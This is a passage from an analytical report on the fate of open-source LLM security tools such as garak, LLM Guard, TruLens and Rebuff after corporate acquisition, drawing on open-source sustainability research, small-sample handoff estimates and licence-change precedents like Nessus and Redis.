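TruEra, which developed TruLens, sold software for monitoring and debugging AI systems. It used the free library to enter the market for testing language models and later added a paid product, so TruLens was part of an open-core business before any larger company became involved. Its developers were also actively developing it, publishing a release about once a week, according to the May 2024 version of TruLens' *Getting Started*.

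Snowflake, a cloud data storage and analysis company, announced that month that it was buying TruEra's platform. Ghoshal reported that at least 37 TruEra employees, including all three co-founders, were due to join Snowflake. This was probably more valuable to the free version than any promise, since the developers who understood the code could keep working on it.

When it made the purchase, Snowflake committed to keeping TruLens open source. It repeated this some weeks later, adding that improvements would be for everyone, "whether on Snowflake or not". By then the developers had already sped up the dashboard's database queries by between 4 and 32 times in their own benchmarks, enabled the groundedness test to process parts of an answer in parallel, and made it easy to use Arctic, Snowflake's own language model, for scoring. Snowflake, which had an obvious interest in the result, published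 a benchmark in which Arctic performed about as well as other leading models.

The project was still active two years later. *TruLens 2.8.1* (Reini, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2026), released on 14 May 2026, connected TruLens to a method for improving prompts automatically. The repository was still in TruEra's GitHub account. The listed authors include Snowflake staff and people with other employers, including one at Databricks, a direct competitor of Snowflake. The list suggests that the project has accepted code from well beyond its owner, but it appears to cover the project's whole history, so it can't show how many outsiders are active now.

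TruLens has had the best outcome of the four acquisitions so far. Releases have continued for two years under its new owner, Snowflake, and there is no sign that Snowflake has tied TruLens to its other products.

### LLM Guard and Protect AI

LLM Guard is a guardrail that developers install in their applications. It runs each prompt through a series of scanners before the model receives it, and each answer through another series before it reaches the user. For example, if a customer types a name and a credit card number, one scanner replaces them with placeholders and keeps the originals in a store called a vault. The model receives only the placeholders, and an output scanner can put the real details back into the reply. Other scanners check for passwords, abusive language, or text written to hijack the model. The final version had 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for answers, according to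 Cankurt's *LLM Guard*.

LLM Guard came from Laiyer AI, a start-up co-founded by Neal Swaelens and Oleksandr Yaremchuk. RepositoryStats' *protectai / llm-guard* dates the repository to 27 July 2023. Six months later, on 31 January 2024, the Seattle security company Protect AI announced its purchase of the start-up. GeekWire reported that the deal brought Protect AI two new employees.

LLM Guard was popular, though less so than the announcement implied. Protect AI (2024) advertised more than 2.5 million downloads a month, but that figure was for the trained models that some of the scanners use. The library itself had about 13,000 downloads a month. Protect AI also described LLM Guard as the default security scanner for LangChain, a widely used framework for building AI applications. Nothing suggests that LLM Guard's founders were about to give it up.

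Protect AI planned to sell a commercial version with more features. It praised the free version for its transparency but did not explicitly promise to maintain it. But CyberMaterial, a security news site, reported that the deal would allow support for the open-source project to continue.

Support continued for a time. By February 2025 the repository had 492 commits, but the latest was three months old. The last release, version 0.3.16, came out that May. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, bought Protect AI, and the LLM Guard repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to Ben in *LLM Guard Is Archived*. Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a replacement, so he has a reason to make the situation sound urgent. But Cankurt also lists the project as archived and cites Protect AI's statement that it no longer maintains the code or the models.

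Ben presents this as a familiar pattern in which the buyer's priorities shift after an acquisition and the free tool suffers. That may be right, but it leaves out the gap in the winter of 2024–25, when work had already become irregular. The first sale may also have prolonged the tool's life. Two founders without a large company behind them might have given up sooner, and LLM Guard was still getting releases more than fifteen months after Protect AI bought it.

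Anyone can still install LLM Guard under the MIT licence, and it will keep working for some time, though less and less well. Its secrets scanner recognizes the formats of known access keys, so it will miss any new format that a vendor introduces. Nobody will retrain the model that detects prompt injection. Users will eventually have to keep LLM Guard's dependencies at old versions or repair the tool themselves.

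One group has published a fork on PyPI with security patches, bug fixes and regular releases. But users have to find it themselves, because the original package name still installs the frozen version.

Protect AI's GitHub account also held Rebuff, another tool for detecting attempts to hijack a prompt. It combined simple rules, a language model, a search for similar known attacks, and "canary" tokens, which are marker words planted in a prompt to make leaks easy to spot. Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to April 2023. The last release came in January 2024, the month Protect AI bought LLM Guard, and the repository was archived in May 2025, according to AppSecSanta. Protect AI may not have needed two similar tools. It isn't clear who first wrote Rebuff or how Protect AI came to own it, so it can't count as a handoff, but it is a second example of a free tool that the company stopped maintaining.

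### None of the cases was a rescue

The table adds garak to the four acquisitions.

| Tool | Route | Activity before the handoff | Free version in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA hired the author by mid-2024 | Regular releases from 2023 | Active, Apache 2.0 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI agreed to buy the company in March 2026 | Frequent releases, 23 staff | Probably active, MIT |
| mcp-scan, now Agent Scan | Snyk bought Invariant Labs in June 2025 | Eleven weeks old and in development | Active, Apache 2.0, but requires a Snyk account |
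| TruLens | Snowflake bought TruEra's platform in May 2024 | About one release a week | Active, open source |
| LLM Guard | Protect AI bought Laiyer AI in January 2024 | Six months old and widely used | Archived, MIT, last release in May 2025 |

Every tool in the table was still maintained when a company took it over. LLM Guard is the only one that has since lost its maintainers, and it lost them under corporate ownership. A sale could save a tool that looks healthy, because a start-up can be close to running out of money while its developers still publish every week. There is no evidence that this happened with these tools, and Promptfoo had raised most of its money less than a year before it was sold.

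The buyers that promised to keep a tool open, OpenAI and Snowflake, appear to have done so. Snyk and Protect AI made no clear promise. Snyk later made its tool require an account, and Protect AI's tool is no longer maintained. The promises may explain the difference, but so may what the companies sell. Snyk and Protect AI sell security software, so a good free scanner can compete with their own products. Snowflake earns its money from data services and OpenAI mainly from its models, so a free testing tool is more like an advertisement for them. NVIDIA, which sells chips, fits the same pattern. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations, and a company with no reason to restrict a tool will also find it easier to promise that it won't.

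The table also can't be used to estimate how often tools do well under a corporate owner. Three of the five are active and free of new conditions, but these cases are known because the tools were popular or the buyers issued press releases. If a company hired a doctoral student and the student's little-used scanner was then abandoned, probably nobody wrote about it. Those who do write about handoffs have their own interests. Buyers announce purchases when hopes are highest, while Ben, who wants readers to switch products, lists other AI tools that closed or stopped developing after a sale and none that prospered.

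Agent Scan has more developers than mcp-scan had and covers more kinds of threat, so someone who cared only about maintenance would call the sale a success. A researcher who wanted to scan thousands of MCP servers would probably disagree, because scanning at that scale requires Snyk's permission.

Another problem is that the companies have owned these tools for very different lengths of time. By October 2026, seven months had passed since Promptfoo's sale. At the same point after their own sales, LLM Guard was still receiving commits and mcp-scan still ran without an account.

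## How often such handoffs happen

There appears to be no published count of how many AI safety or security tools have passed to companies. Some researchers have catalogued the tools and others have measured how long projects stay active, but nobody seems to have followed a set of tools to see what became of them. We can't calculate a rate from well-known handoffs such as garak's, because a rate also depends on the tools that no company took over. The nearest evidence comes from studies of abandonment. We can also make a rough estimate by starting from a list of tools compiled before most of the handoffs.

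### When a project loses its core developers

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied what happened to popular projects when the people who knew the code best left. They began with the 500 most-starred GitHub repositories in each of six programming languages (stars work like public bookmarks). They kept 1,932 after removing projects that had less than two years of activity, were missing part of their history, weren't software, or were labeled "unmaintained".

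They then identified each project's core developers. Their program estimated who knew each file best, based on who had created and changed it, and picked the smallest group of people who were the main authors of at least half the files. The size of this group is called the truck factor, the number of people who would have to be hit by a truck before the project was in serious trouble. The truck factor was one for 57% of the projects.

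A project counted as having lost its core developers if all of them had made their last commit at least a year before the project's latest commit. This had happened to 315 projects (16%), most often in their first two years of development. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that new core developers later emerged. Of the surviving projects, 86% recovered with a single new core developer. In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the loss, and in 41% they had all arrived after it.

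Avelino and colleagues wrote to these new core developers and received 33 replies. About half said they had stepped in because they used the project themselves, often at work. Another common reason was wanting to contribute to open source, and only 13% mentioned being paid. They most often named lack of time and lack of access to the main repository as obstacles. Sometimes the only people who could grant access had disappeared.

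These answers suggest that companies rarely rescue abandoned projects. If the 13% applied to all 128 survivors, paid developers would have revived about 17 of the 1,932 projects, or less than 1%. This estimate is crude because it rests on about four replies. Paid developers don't necessarily bring a project under their employer's control, so the share taken over by companies would be lower still. The estimate doesn't cover companies that take over healthy projects, as NVIDIA did with garak.

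The survival rate of 41% is probably too high for small safety tools. Read literally, the rule misses any project that gets no commits after its only developer stops, because the developer's last commit is then also the project's latest. The 187 projects that didn't recover still received a median of 126 commits after their core developers left. Few single-author scanners would get that many after their author left. Removing the projects labelled as unmaintained would have raised the survival rate too.

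Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the same terms. *Myth* (2024), which questions how much the loss of core developers matters, cites research on 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break. Of those developers, 45% stopped contributing to a project for at least a year, and those who left had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. Some apparent losses are therefore long absences. When Avelino and colleagues tested their threshold, they found that 18% of core developers had at some point returned after more than a year without a commit. For gaps of more than six months, the figure was 41%, which is a reason to be careful with studies that use the shorter threshold.

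### What researchers have counted among AI tools

Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools from 312 organizations and recorded who had built each one. Of these tools, 77.9% were free and open source. Companies had built 75% of the tools that give auditors controlled access to a vendor's data or models, but only 19% of the tools for collecting data from outside, most of which came from nonprofits, government agencies and academics. Not-for-profit bodies had also written 77% of the statements of principles, which need little upkeep.

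Ojewale and colleagues assembled the catalogue between August 2022 and September 2023, and labelled each builder as a company, a nonprofit, a government body or an academic institution. It can't show which tools changed hands afterwards.

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recording what became of the tools. It covers 28 open-source tools that test robustness, or how well a machine-learning model copes with hostile or unusual inputs. Eleven came from an earlier comparison, and 17 came from a GitHub search that produced 334 more candidates. The rejected candidates were mostly tutorials, duplicates and code that only reproduced a single paper. On 21 January 2026, five of the 28 tools had received a commit in the previous 180 days, 22 had not, and the owner of the remaining one, PromptBench, had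 archived it.

The 180-day rule somewhat overstates how many tools were inactive. Six of the 22 inactive tools had received commits earlier in 2025, so with a one-year threshold as many as 11 of the 28 could have counted as active. But 17 had received no commits in all of 2025, including CleverHans, which had more stars than any other tool in the study.

Tools that began in companies did not clearly last longer than academic ones. Owotogbe and colleagues list seven tools from industry, two of them active, and 20 from academia, three of them active. These numbers are too small to show a difference. IBM had given one of the two active industry tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, to a foundation in 2020. Owotogbe and colleagues recorded where each tool came from but not whether it later changed hands.

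Their estimate of how long the tools stay active is still useful. The typical tool became inactive after about three years (the paper gives medians of 2.89 and 3.39 years). Several known handoffs came much earlier, when garak, LLM Guard and mcp-scan were each about a year old or younger. Companies seem to want tools that are new and gaining users. By the time a tool is likely to need rescuing, companies may have lost interest or built their own.

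Much research code never reaches the point where a company might take it over. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined papers on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, and on attacks that get around a model's safeguards. The 31 papers that introduced a safety benchmark (a standard set of tests) had 27 public repositories between them, while the 382 other papers had only 168. The researchers also reviewed the benchmark code and tried to run it. They found that its quality had substantial room for improvement and had not risen significantly over the period they studied.

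### Following a list from December 2023

To estimate how often handoffs happen, someone has to choose the tools before knowing what happened to them. *12 Top LLM Security Tools* (Shah, 2023) is a suitable list. Lakera, which sells its own guardrail, published it in December 2023, probably on the 11th, although the article is also dated the 21st. Four of the 12 entries were commercial products, including Lakera's, which was listed first. The other eight had public code.

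| Tool | Who held it in December 2023 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Derczynski | NVIDIA took it over; still active in September 2026 |
| LLM Guard | Laiyer AI, a start-up | Protect AI bought the start-up in January 2024 and later stopped maintaining the tool |
| Rebuff | Unclear | With Protect AI by June 2024; archived in May 2025 |
| LLMFuzzer | Its author | Abandoned by May 2024 |
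| Vigil | Its author, Adam Swanda | No change to the code between January 2024 and spring 2025 |
| BurpGPT | Its author | Free edition abandoned by December 2024 in favour of a paid one |
| EscalateGPT | Tenable, a security company | Still Tenable's in March 2025; last change in October 2024 |
| G-3PO | Tenable | Unclear |

LLM Guard was under active development when the list appeared, with new versions released on 25 November and 21 December 2023, according to Protect AI's changelog. The November version used a new model for detecting prompt injection, the hijacking of a language model through text in its input. In *Announcing LLM Guard 0.3.3 Release*, the start-up Laiyer AI said it had trained the model because nobody in open source was making a concerted effort to keep such detectors up to date. It wanted to continue the work of Jasper Schwenzow of Deepset, who had built an earlier detector.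 Someone can therefore build a successor to ageing research code without a handoff.

Two other tools had notices saying that maintenance had stopped. LLMFuzzer sent many varied inputs to applications to find weaknesses, and Shah described ambitious plans for it, including an autonomous attack mode. Within about five months its GitHub page, *LLMFuzzer*, said that the project was no longer actively maintained and that others were welcome to fork it. *burpgpt* described the free edition of BurpGPT as "no longer maintained or functional" and directed users to BurpGPT Pro.

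Development of Vigil, which checked prompts for signs of an attack, stopped without any announcement. Swanda regarded it more as a demonstration of what was possible than as a tool for production. He told a reporter that he planned to keep developing it in the near term, according to Help Net Security's *Vigil*, but Ecosyste.ms records the last change on 31 January 2024. The repository was still in his account in spring 2025, and he hadn't archived it. Fourteen months without a change would count as abandonment by most researchers' thresholds, though he may have resumed work since.

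Tenable's two tools, EscalateGPT and G-3PO, were never candidates for this kind of takeover because a company already owned them. *Tenable Developing Four Generative AI Tools for Security Research* (Comeau, April 2023) describes the research programme that produced both. They also aren't AI safety tools in the usual sense. EscalateGPT uses a language model to look for risky permissions in Amazon cloud accounts, and G-3PO uses one to explain compiled programs to people who are reverse engineering them. BurpGPT isn't one either, since it uses a language model to find weaknesses in websites. The other five tools on the list test or protect AI systems.

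Rebuff is the hardest to classify because it is unclear how it came to Protect AI. Protect AI listed it among its own open-source tools by June 2024, and Ecosyste.ms shows the last change to the code that August. This leaves two definite handoffs, garak and LLM Guard, and one possible handoff, Rebuff.

Two of the eight tools is 25%, but with so few tools the true rate could be very different. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which is designed to work with small samples. If *k* of *n* tools changed hands and *p* = *k*/*n*, the limits of the interval are

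(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For two of eight, this gives 7% to 59%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give −5% to 55%, and a negative share is impossible.

| Tools counted | Handoffs | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, without Rebuff as a handoff | 2 | 25% | 7% to 59% |
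| All eight, with Rebuff as a handoff | 3 | 38% | 14% to 69% |
| Five safety tools, without Rebuff as a handoff | 2 | 40% | 12% to 77% |
| Five safety tools, with Rebuff as a handoff | 3 | 60% | 23% to 88% |

The figures for the five safety tools are more relevant here. If Protect AI already owned Rebuff in December 2023, Rebuff doesn't belong in the sample, which leaves two handoffs among four tools, with an interval of 15% to 85%. All these versions of the estimate are consistent with handoffs being fairly common among well-known tools over almost three years, but we can't tell from them whether a typical tool's chance was one in six or four in five.

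Three tools on the list, LLMFuzzer, Vigil and the free edition of BurpGPT, lost their maintainers, and no company seems to have adopted any of them. Zero rescues out of three is compatible with a true rate as high as 56%, but it agrees with what Avelino and colleagues found in open source generally.

No safety tool on the list clearly stayed with its original author as free, maintained software. Of the five, only garak was definitely still active under its original name in 2026. LLM Guard and Rebuff both ended up with a company that stopped maintaining them, so a takeover does not guarantee that a tool will be maintained.

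### Why these shares are probably too high

Shah's list names tools that people had already noticed. Many more scanners and filters existed in December 2023, most of them in repositories with few users. A company has little reason to take over a tool that its customers haven't heard of. Some tools never become public, and the auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed often built their own from scratch. If the sample included all of these tools, the share that passed to companies would almost certainly fall, perhaps to a few per cent.

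Popularity also complicates comparisons between the tools that companies took over and the tools they didn't. In spring 2025, Rebuff had about 1,270 stars and Vigil 368, while LLM Guard had 3,200 by October 2026, according to Cankurt. This ranking is consistent with companies choosing popular tools. But LLM Guard had longer to collect stars, and a new owner's publicity can attract users, so the handoffs may have caused some of the difference. For the same reason, garak's survival and Vigil's inactivity can't show how a takeover affects a tool.

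Press releases about acquisitions make handoffs look even more common. When Swanda stopped updating Vigil, the only sign was the date of the last change. Starting from a fixed list of tools removes most of this problem, because Vigil stays in the denominator whether or not anybody writes about it.

Counts of handoffs can also miss the effect of hiring. If a company hires a tool's author to work on something else, the tool may look abandoned even though the hire ended its development. A company can also hire the author long before the repository moves, so a researcher who checked only repository addresses in the summer of 2024 would have recorded garak as still belonging to its author.

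The Wilson interval doesn't account for any of these biases. It treats the tools as independent random draws from a larger population, but they weren't drawn at random and aren't fully independent. If Rebuff counts, Protect AI accounts for two of the three handoffs, so the result depends heavily on one company's plans. The period may also have been unusual. Language-model security was a new market at the end of 2023, and security companies that wanted to enter it quickly had a reason to buy. The robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied are mostly older, and companies may have been less interested in them.

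A much better estimate would not be difficult to make. If the true share were about 30%, a random sample of around 80 tools would measure it to within ten percentage points. Ojewale and colleagues' catalogue includes 98 tools with GitHub repositories, all chosen by September 2023 and labelled by type of builder. A researcher could exclude the tools that companies already owned and look up the rest. A GitHub repository keeps the same ID when its name or owner changes, as happened with mcp-scan, so most transfers would be easy to detect. Finding cases where a company hired a tool's author would take longer, because someone would have to check who employed each tool's main developers and when they started.

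## What studies of company-run open-source projects found

Nobody has yet followed a large set of safety tools over time, so the best evidence about company control comes from bigger open-source projects. Researchers have measured who contributes to these projects, who leaves, and what happens when an owner changes the licence. Most of these studies can show only a correlation between company control and an outcome. A study of the machine-learning library PyTorch comes closer to showing causation, because control of PyTorch changed suddenly.

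### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

Meta released PyTorch, which developers use to build and train neural networks, under the permissive BSD licence. Meta's employees have made about 71% of the project's commits. Mark Zuckerberg has spoken publicly about how much Meta gains from the improvements outside developers contribute, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024).

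In September 2022 Meta announced that it was handing PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the new foundation pays for hosting and events and has a governing board of member companies, while the project kept its existing technical leadership. The move changed who controlled PyTorch, but the licence stayed the same, so it didn't affect who could use the software.

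Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, expected the move to matter most to chip makers. A chip maker has to write code that connects PyTorch to its own chips and has little value anywhere else. If Meta had later dropped support for those chips, the chip maker would have lost its investment. Economists call it a hold-up problem when a company invests too little because someone else could later reduce the value of the investment. A company that only builds applications on PyTorch risks less because it uses commands that all users share and that Meta is unlikely to change much.

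To test this, Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and recorded whether each made a commit in each month. They worked out employers from email addresses and GitHub profiles, and manually checked anyone with more than 100 commits. A few companies had heard about the plan before the announcement, so the researchers treated April to September 2022 as a transition period.

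Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in another over the same months. For chip makers and other outside companies, the calculation is

(chip makers after − chip makers before) − (others after − others before)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as general growth in AI, cancels out. The table gives the monthly rates that follow from the regression results.

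| Contributors | Active in an average month, before | During the transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Employees of other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| All outside companies together | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Meta employees | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The chip makers' rate rose by about ten points while that of the other companies fell by about one. The difference between these changes, before rounding, is 11.5 points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 17), so this result is fairly firm. Relative to people with no known company, the rise for outside companies as a whole was 3.1 points, which is not statistically significant (interval about −1 to 7).

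Yue and Nagle report these changes as increases of 25.7% for all outside companies and 47.1% for chip makers, and a fall of 12.1% for the others. The two increases are too low as changes from the rate before the move. Yue and Nagle calculated the first by dividing the rise by the later rate, and for the second they also mixed the chip makers' starting level into the rise. Based on the figures in the table, the rate for all outside companies rose by about 35% and the rate for chip makers roughly doubled.

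Meta's employees became more active during the transition and then less active, and many of its experienced maintainers made their last commit shortly before the announcement. Because Meta's employees had done most of the work, PyTorch as a whole gained very little. Yue and Nagle do not attribute Meta's decline to the move, since Meta chose the timing and may have given up control because it already wanted to invest less.

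The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 could also explain the chip makers' increase, if it affected them more than other companies. Yue and Nagle therefore made the same comparison in TensorFlow, a rival library that stayed under Google's control. Chip makers showed no similar increase there relative to other companies, so a general AI boom is an unlikely explanation.

The comparison can't rule out a cause specific to PyTorch, such as its growing popularity among researchers. Few individuals moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch, but a chip maker could have shifted its effort by assigning different employees to PyTorch. Much of the increase also came during the transition, when few companies knew about the plan. The chip makers that drove the later increase had no seats on the original board, and some may have started before they heard Meta was leaving. The move probably encouraged chip makers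 to contribute, but its effect may be smaller than the table suggests.

Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had an interest in the result. However, the finding of almost no overall gain does little to promote the foundation.

Safety tools such as garak moved in the opposite direction, from an author or a start-up to a larger company. If the effect also works in reverse, the contributors most likely to hold back are companies that have to write code to make the tool work with their own products. For garak, these would be rival model vendors and companies that sell guardrails. They have much less to lose than a chip maker. Intel's employees made 1,058 commits to PyTorch during the study period, whereas a vendor can connect its model to garak with a single plugin, and users often need only a configuration file. People who only run garak's tests are more like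 PyTorch's application developers, who didn't contribute more when Meta left.

Meta's reduced role in PyTorch may be more relevant to small tools. Several large companies were ready to do more work on PyTorch as Meta did less. A scanner with three paid developers has no such companies to rely on, so a change that made outsiders more willing to contribute could still leave it worse off if the owner cut back.

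### Newcomers, dominant companies and companies that leave

A company's control over a project may also affect how many people join it and how long they stay. *Inflow and Retention in OSS Communities with Commercial Involvement* (2016) compares three application servers, which are programs that run other business software. All three implemented the same Java specification, so their developers did similar work under different forms of company control. The researchers used interviews and published material to find out how each company had behaved, and the projects' records to find out when people joined and left.

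Fewer outsiders joined projects where a company had full control and was heavily involved, but contributors stayed longer. More outsiders joined when companies shared control, even as commercial involvement grew. These results make sense, since employees stay because the project is their job, and outsiders may see little point in joining a project whose direction they can't influence. But there were only three projects, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. A company may also take full control of a project because too few outsiders were joining it.

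NVIDIA has full control of garak, so on this evidence garak should keep its paid developers but attract fewer newcomers than it would under shared control. However, Derczynski controlled the project alone before NVIDIA did, so shared control was never the alternative. The study doesn't show whether outsiders are more willing to join a project run by a company or by a single academic.

Company involvement may also speed up maintenance. *How commercial involvement affects open source projects* (Ma, Zhou and Riehle, 2013) examined records from three projects and found that as companies became more involved, projects resolved issues faster and paid developers came to report most of the issues. The paper took the faster times as a sign that users were better off. But paid developers often report a problem just before fixing it, so the average time could have fallen even if outsiders waited as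 long as ever.

Capiluppi, Stol and Boldyreff also found benefits when they studied the programming tools Eclipse and jEdit and the online-course system Moodle. With companies involved, projects sustained their productivity and increased their output. Such comparisons are difficult to interpret because companies can choose which projects to join and have good reason to choose ones that are already doing well.

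The least favourable evidence comes from OpenStack, a large collection of programs for running cloud-computing services. In *Corporate dominance in open source ecosystems*, Zhang, Stol and colleagues (2022) were concerned that a dominant company might crowd out other contributors and threaten a project's survival. According to the findings quoted by Wilson (2024), more than 73% of OpenStack's repositories had a dominant company, and projects with one were less likely to survive.

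This is a correlation, and cause and effect could run either way. A dominant company might drive other contributors away, or it might look dominant because everyone else had already left. The study names one of its five patterns "last remaining", which suggests that the second case occurs. Two others, "early incubation" and "full-time hosting", sound more like a company starting or supporting a project than pushing anyone out. Survival could differ greatly between these patterns, and a single figure for all dominated projects would not show that.

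The comparison is also a poor match for a tool with one main author, because the alternative to one company dominating OpenStack was usually several companies working on it. When NVIDIA's employees became the main developers of garak, a dominant team replaced one dominant person. That may have reduced the risk from an individual leaving while adding the risk that a company would lose interest.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* that companies are OpenStack's main contributors but often withdraw their employees, for a variety of reasons. According to *Who Will Stop Contributing to OSS Projects*, researchers know much less about such withdrawals than about volunteers who leave. OpenStack has other companies that can continue the work, but LLM Guard had no comparable group of contributors when Protect AI stopped maintaining it.

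Treating all companies alike may be a mistake. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cite research on Eclipse and the GNOME desktop that distinguishes companies that build a community and sell services from those that depend on product sales. Service companies gain when more outsiders take part, while product companies have more reason to decide the project's direction themselves.

### What an owner can close

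A new owner can delete the official copy of a tool and can sometimes publish the next version under different terms, but it can't withdraw the licence on versions that people already have.

If one person or company owns all the copyrights in a tool, that owner can sell a closed version without anyone's permission, even if the public version is under the GPL. Outside contributions complicate this because each contributor, or their employer, normally owns the copyright in the code the contributor wrote.

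Under a permissive licence, this mixed ownership hardly limits the company, which only has to keep the required copyright and licence notices. A product like NeMo Auditor can therefore contain garak and still require a paid licence. Under the GPL, the company would need contributors' consent to relicense the code, as Derczynski would have needed to relicense garak. A single contributor who refused or couldn't be found could hold up the change.

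Companies can avoid this problem with a contributor licence agreement. Some agreements transfer the copyright to the company, while others leave it with the contributor but let the company publish the code under other terms. An agreement can also require the company to keep the contribution available as open source.

| Licence of the tool | Without an agreement that allows relicensing | With all the copyrights, or an agreement that allows relicensing |
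|---|---|---|
| Permissive | The owner can close later versions, and so can anyone else | The same |
| Copyleft | The owner needs permission from each contributor or has to replace their code | The owner can close later versions, but nobody else can |

A broad contributor agreement therefore gives a company the greatest advantage over its competitors when the tool is under a copyleft licence, because the public has to share the source code of any modified version it distributes, while the company can sell a closed one. Because Derczynski changed garak's licence to Apache 2.0, NVIDIA could close later versions whatever its contributor agreement allows. The owners of Promptfoo, Agent Scan and LLM Guard could do the same with their tools.

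### Nessus and OpenVAS

Nessus, which scans the computers on a network for known weaknesses, is the closest precedent for making a tool like garak closed-source. Like garak, it started as a free project with one founder, Renaud Deraison, who began it in 1998 and released it under the GPL. It later became a product of Tenable, the security company that made two of the tools on Shah's list.

Tenable changed the Nessus scanner to a proprietary licence when it released version 3 on 5 October 2005. Tenable needed permission to include other people's GPL code in a closed program. So it must have held the rights to each part of version 3, obtained permission to use it or written it anew. Tenable could not close Nessus 2 in this way, and anyone could continue developing that version.

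Penetration testers, security specialists who attack systems with the owners' permission, proposed a fork of Nessus, and Tim Brown announced it on the technology site Slashdot within days of Tenable's change. They first called it GNessUs and later renamed it OpenVAS. The German company Greenbone now develops it, and most of its components are still under the GPL. Its tests are still written in the Nessus Attack Scripting Language.

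Maintaining the fork was harder than copying the scanner. A network scanner needs new tests whenever someone discovers a new weakness, so the fork's developers had to replace the work that Tenable was no longer giving away. OpenVAS now has a daily feed of tests, which contained more than 50,000 by January 2019. Greenbone funds development partly by selling subscriptions. People who wanted a free scanner got one, but they now depend on another company that offers both free and paid versions.

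garak would face a similar task if NVIDIA closed it. A fork could begin with every probe, detector and connector in the last open version, but its maintainers would have to add new attacks and keep up with changes at model vendors. The licence would also put them in a weaker position than OpenVAS. Under the GPL, Tenable can't put OpenVAS's improvements into the closed version of Nessus without permission. Apache 2.0 would let NVIDIA use a fork's improvements in a closed garak. The fork's developers could prevent that by releasing their new code under version 3 of the GPL, which is compatible with Apache 2.0.

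Nessus shows that a company can close a popular scanner and that a fork can last for two decades, but one case can't show how likely either outcome is. People still discuss the fork, OpenVAS, because it survived. A failed fork of a forgotten scanner would be much harder to find.

### Who stayed after recent licence changes

*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) examined three cases in which a company moved its software to terms that don't meet the standard definition of open source, and other developers responded with a fork. The three projects were Elasticsearch, a search program; Terraform, which helps companies set up cloud services; and Redis, a fast database. Foster collected the code changes from GitHub and identified the employers of regular contributors, defined as people with at least ten commits to Elasticsearch or five to the other projects.

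| Project and date of the change | Regular outside contributors in the year before | Regular outside contributors afterwards | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, February 2021 | 3 people, 1% of commits | 2 people, 1% | OpenSearch |
| Terraform, August 2023 | 2 people, 1% | 2 people, 1% | OpenTofu |
| Redis, March 2024 | 12 people, 54% | None | Valkey |

The last column of figures covers one year for Elasticsearch and Terraform and six months for Redis. Elasticsearch and Terraform lost almost no regular contributors because nearly all of those contributors already worked for the owner. Redis lost all of its regular outside contributors, who had made more than half of its commits. Eighteen of the 29 regular contributors to the Valkey fork had worked on Redis before.

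Amazon created the OpenSearch fork so that it could keep selling a search service. Seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the new lines in the first year. In the last year before Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, its regular Amazon contributors wrote 63%. None of the contributors to the OpenTofu fork had worked on Terraform, but 31 people at 11 organizations contributed regularly in its first year. One company, Spacelift, still wrote more than half of the new lines.

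Foster concludes that these forks tend to have contributors from more organizations than the original projects, especially when they begin under a foundation. The evidence is thin because there are only three forks and Foster chose cases in which a fork existed. That selection also means the study can't show how often a licence change leads to a successful fork. The three cases do show that developers can take over a large program they hadn't worked on before, if companies that depend on it will pay for their time.

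garak looks more like Elasticsearch or Terraform than Redis. NVIDIA's employees make most of the changes, so closing it would cost NVIDIA relatively little outside work. The threat of losing contributors would not do much to discourage the change. A fork could still succeed if the companies that build products on garak paid people to maintain it, but no company has publicly taken on that role.

In 2018 the company behind Redis published a statement that the database would always remain under the BSD licence. It changed the licence less than six years later, saying that cloud companies were profiting from its work and making the business hard to sustain. A similar promise from the new owner of a safety tool has some value, because breaking it would be embarrassing, but it doesn't bind the owner as the licence on an existing version does.

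Moving a project away from an open-source licence may not help the company financially. Foster cites an analysis by Rachel Stephens of the research firm RedMonk, who looked at the finances of several companies that had changed their licences and found no evidence that the change helped. Elastic, the owner of Elasticsearch, added an open-source licence again in August 2024, three and a half years after its original change. By then OpenSearch was an established rival.

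### How rare closure is

Someone who trusts corporate owners could reasonably object that most company-run projects stay open source. Foster counts about 18 projects that software vendors moved from open-source licences to more restrictive ones between 2018 and late 2024, and describes the practice as rare, though growing. The count covers companies whose main business is selling software or services, so it may miss changes by other kinds of owner.

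There doesn't seem to be a count of comparable projects that could have closed, so the closure rate can't be calculated. Eighteen closures over almost seven years would be 9% of 200 projects but under 1% of 2,000. The objection is probably right about open source as a whole, because there are many company-run projects and few known closures. But the risk may be much higher for a popular tool whose owner depends on selling it.

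How the owner makes money matters more here than the overall average. Elastic, HashiCorp (which owns Terraform) and Redis all sold products based on the software they closed, and they worried about larger companies selling the same thing. NVIDIA, OpenAI and Snowflake earn most of their money elsewhere, so they have less reason to close their testing tools. They also have less to lose if they stop funding a tool when priorities change.

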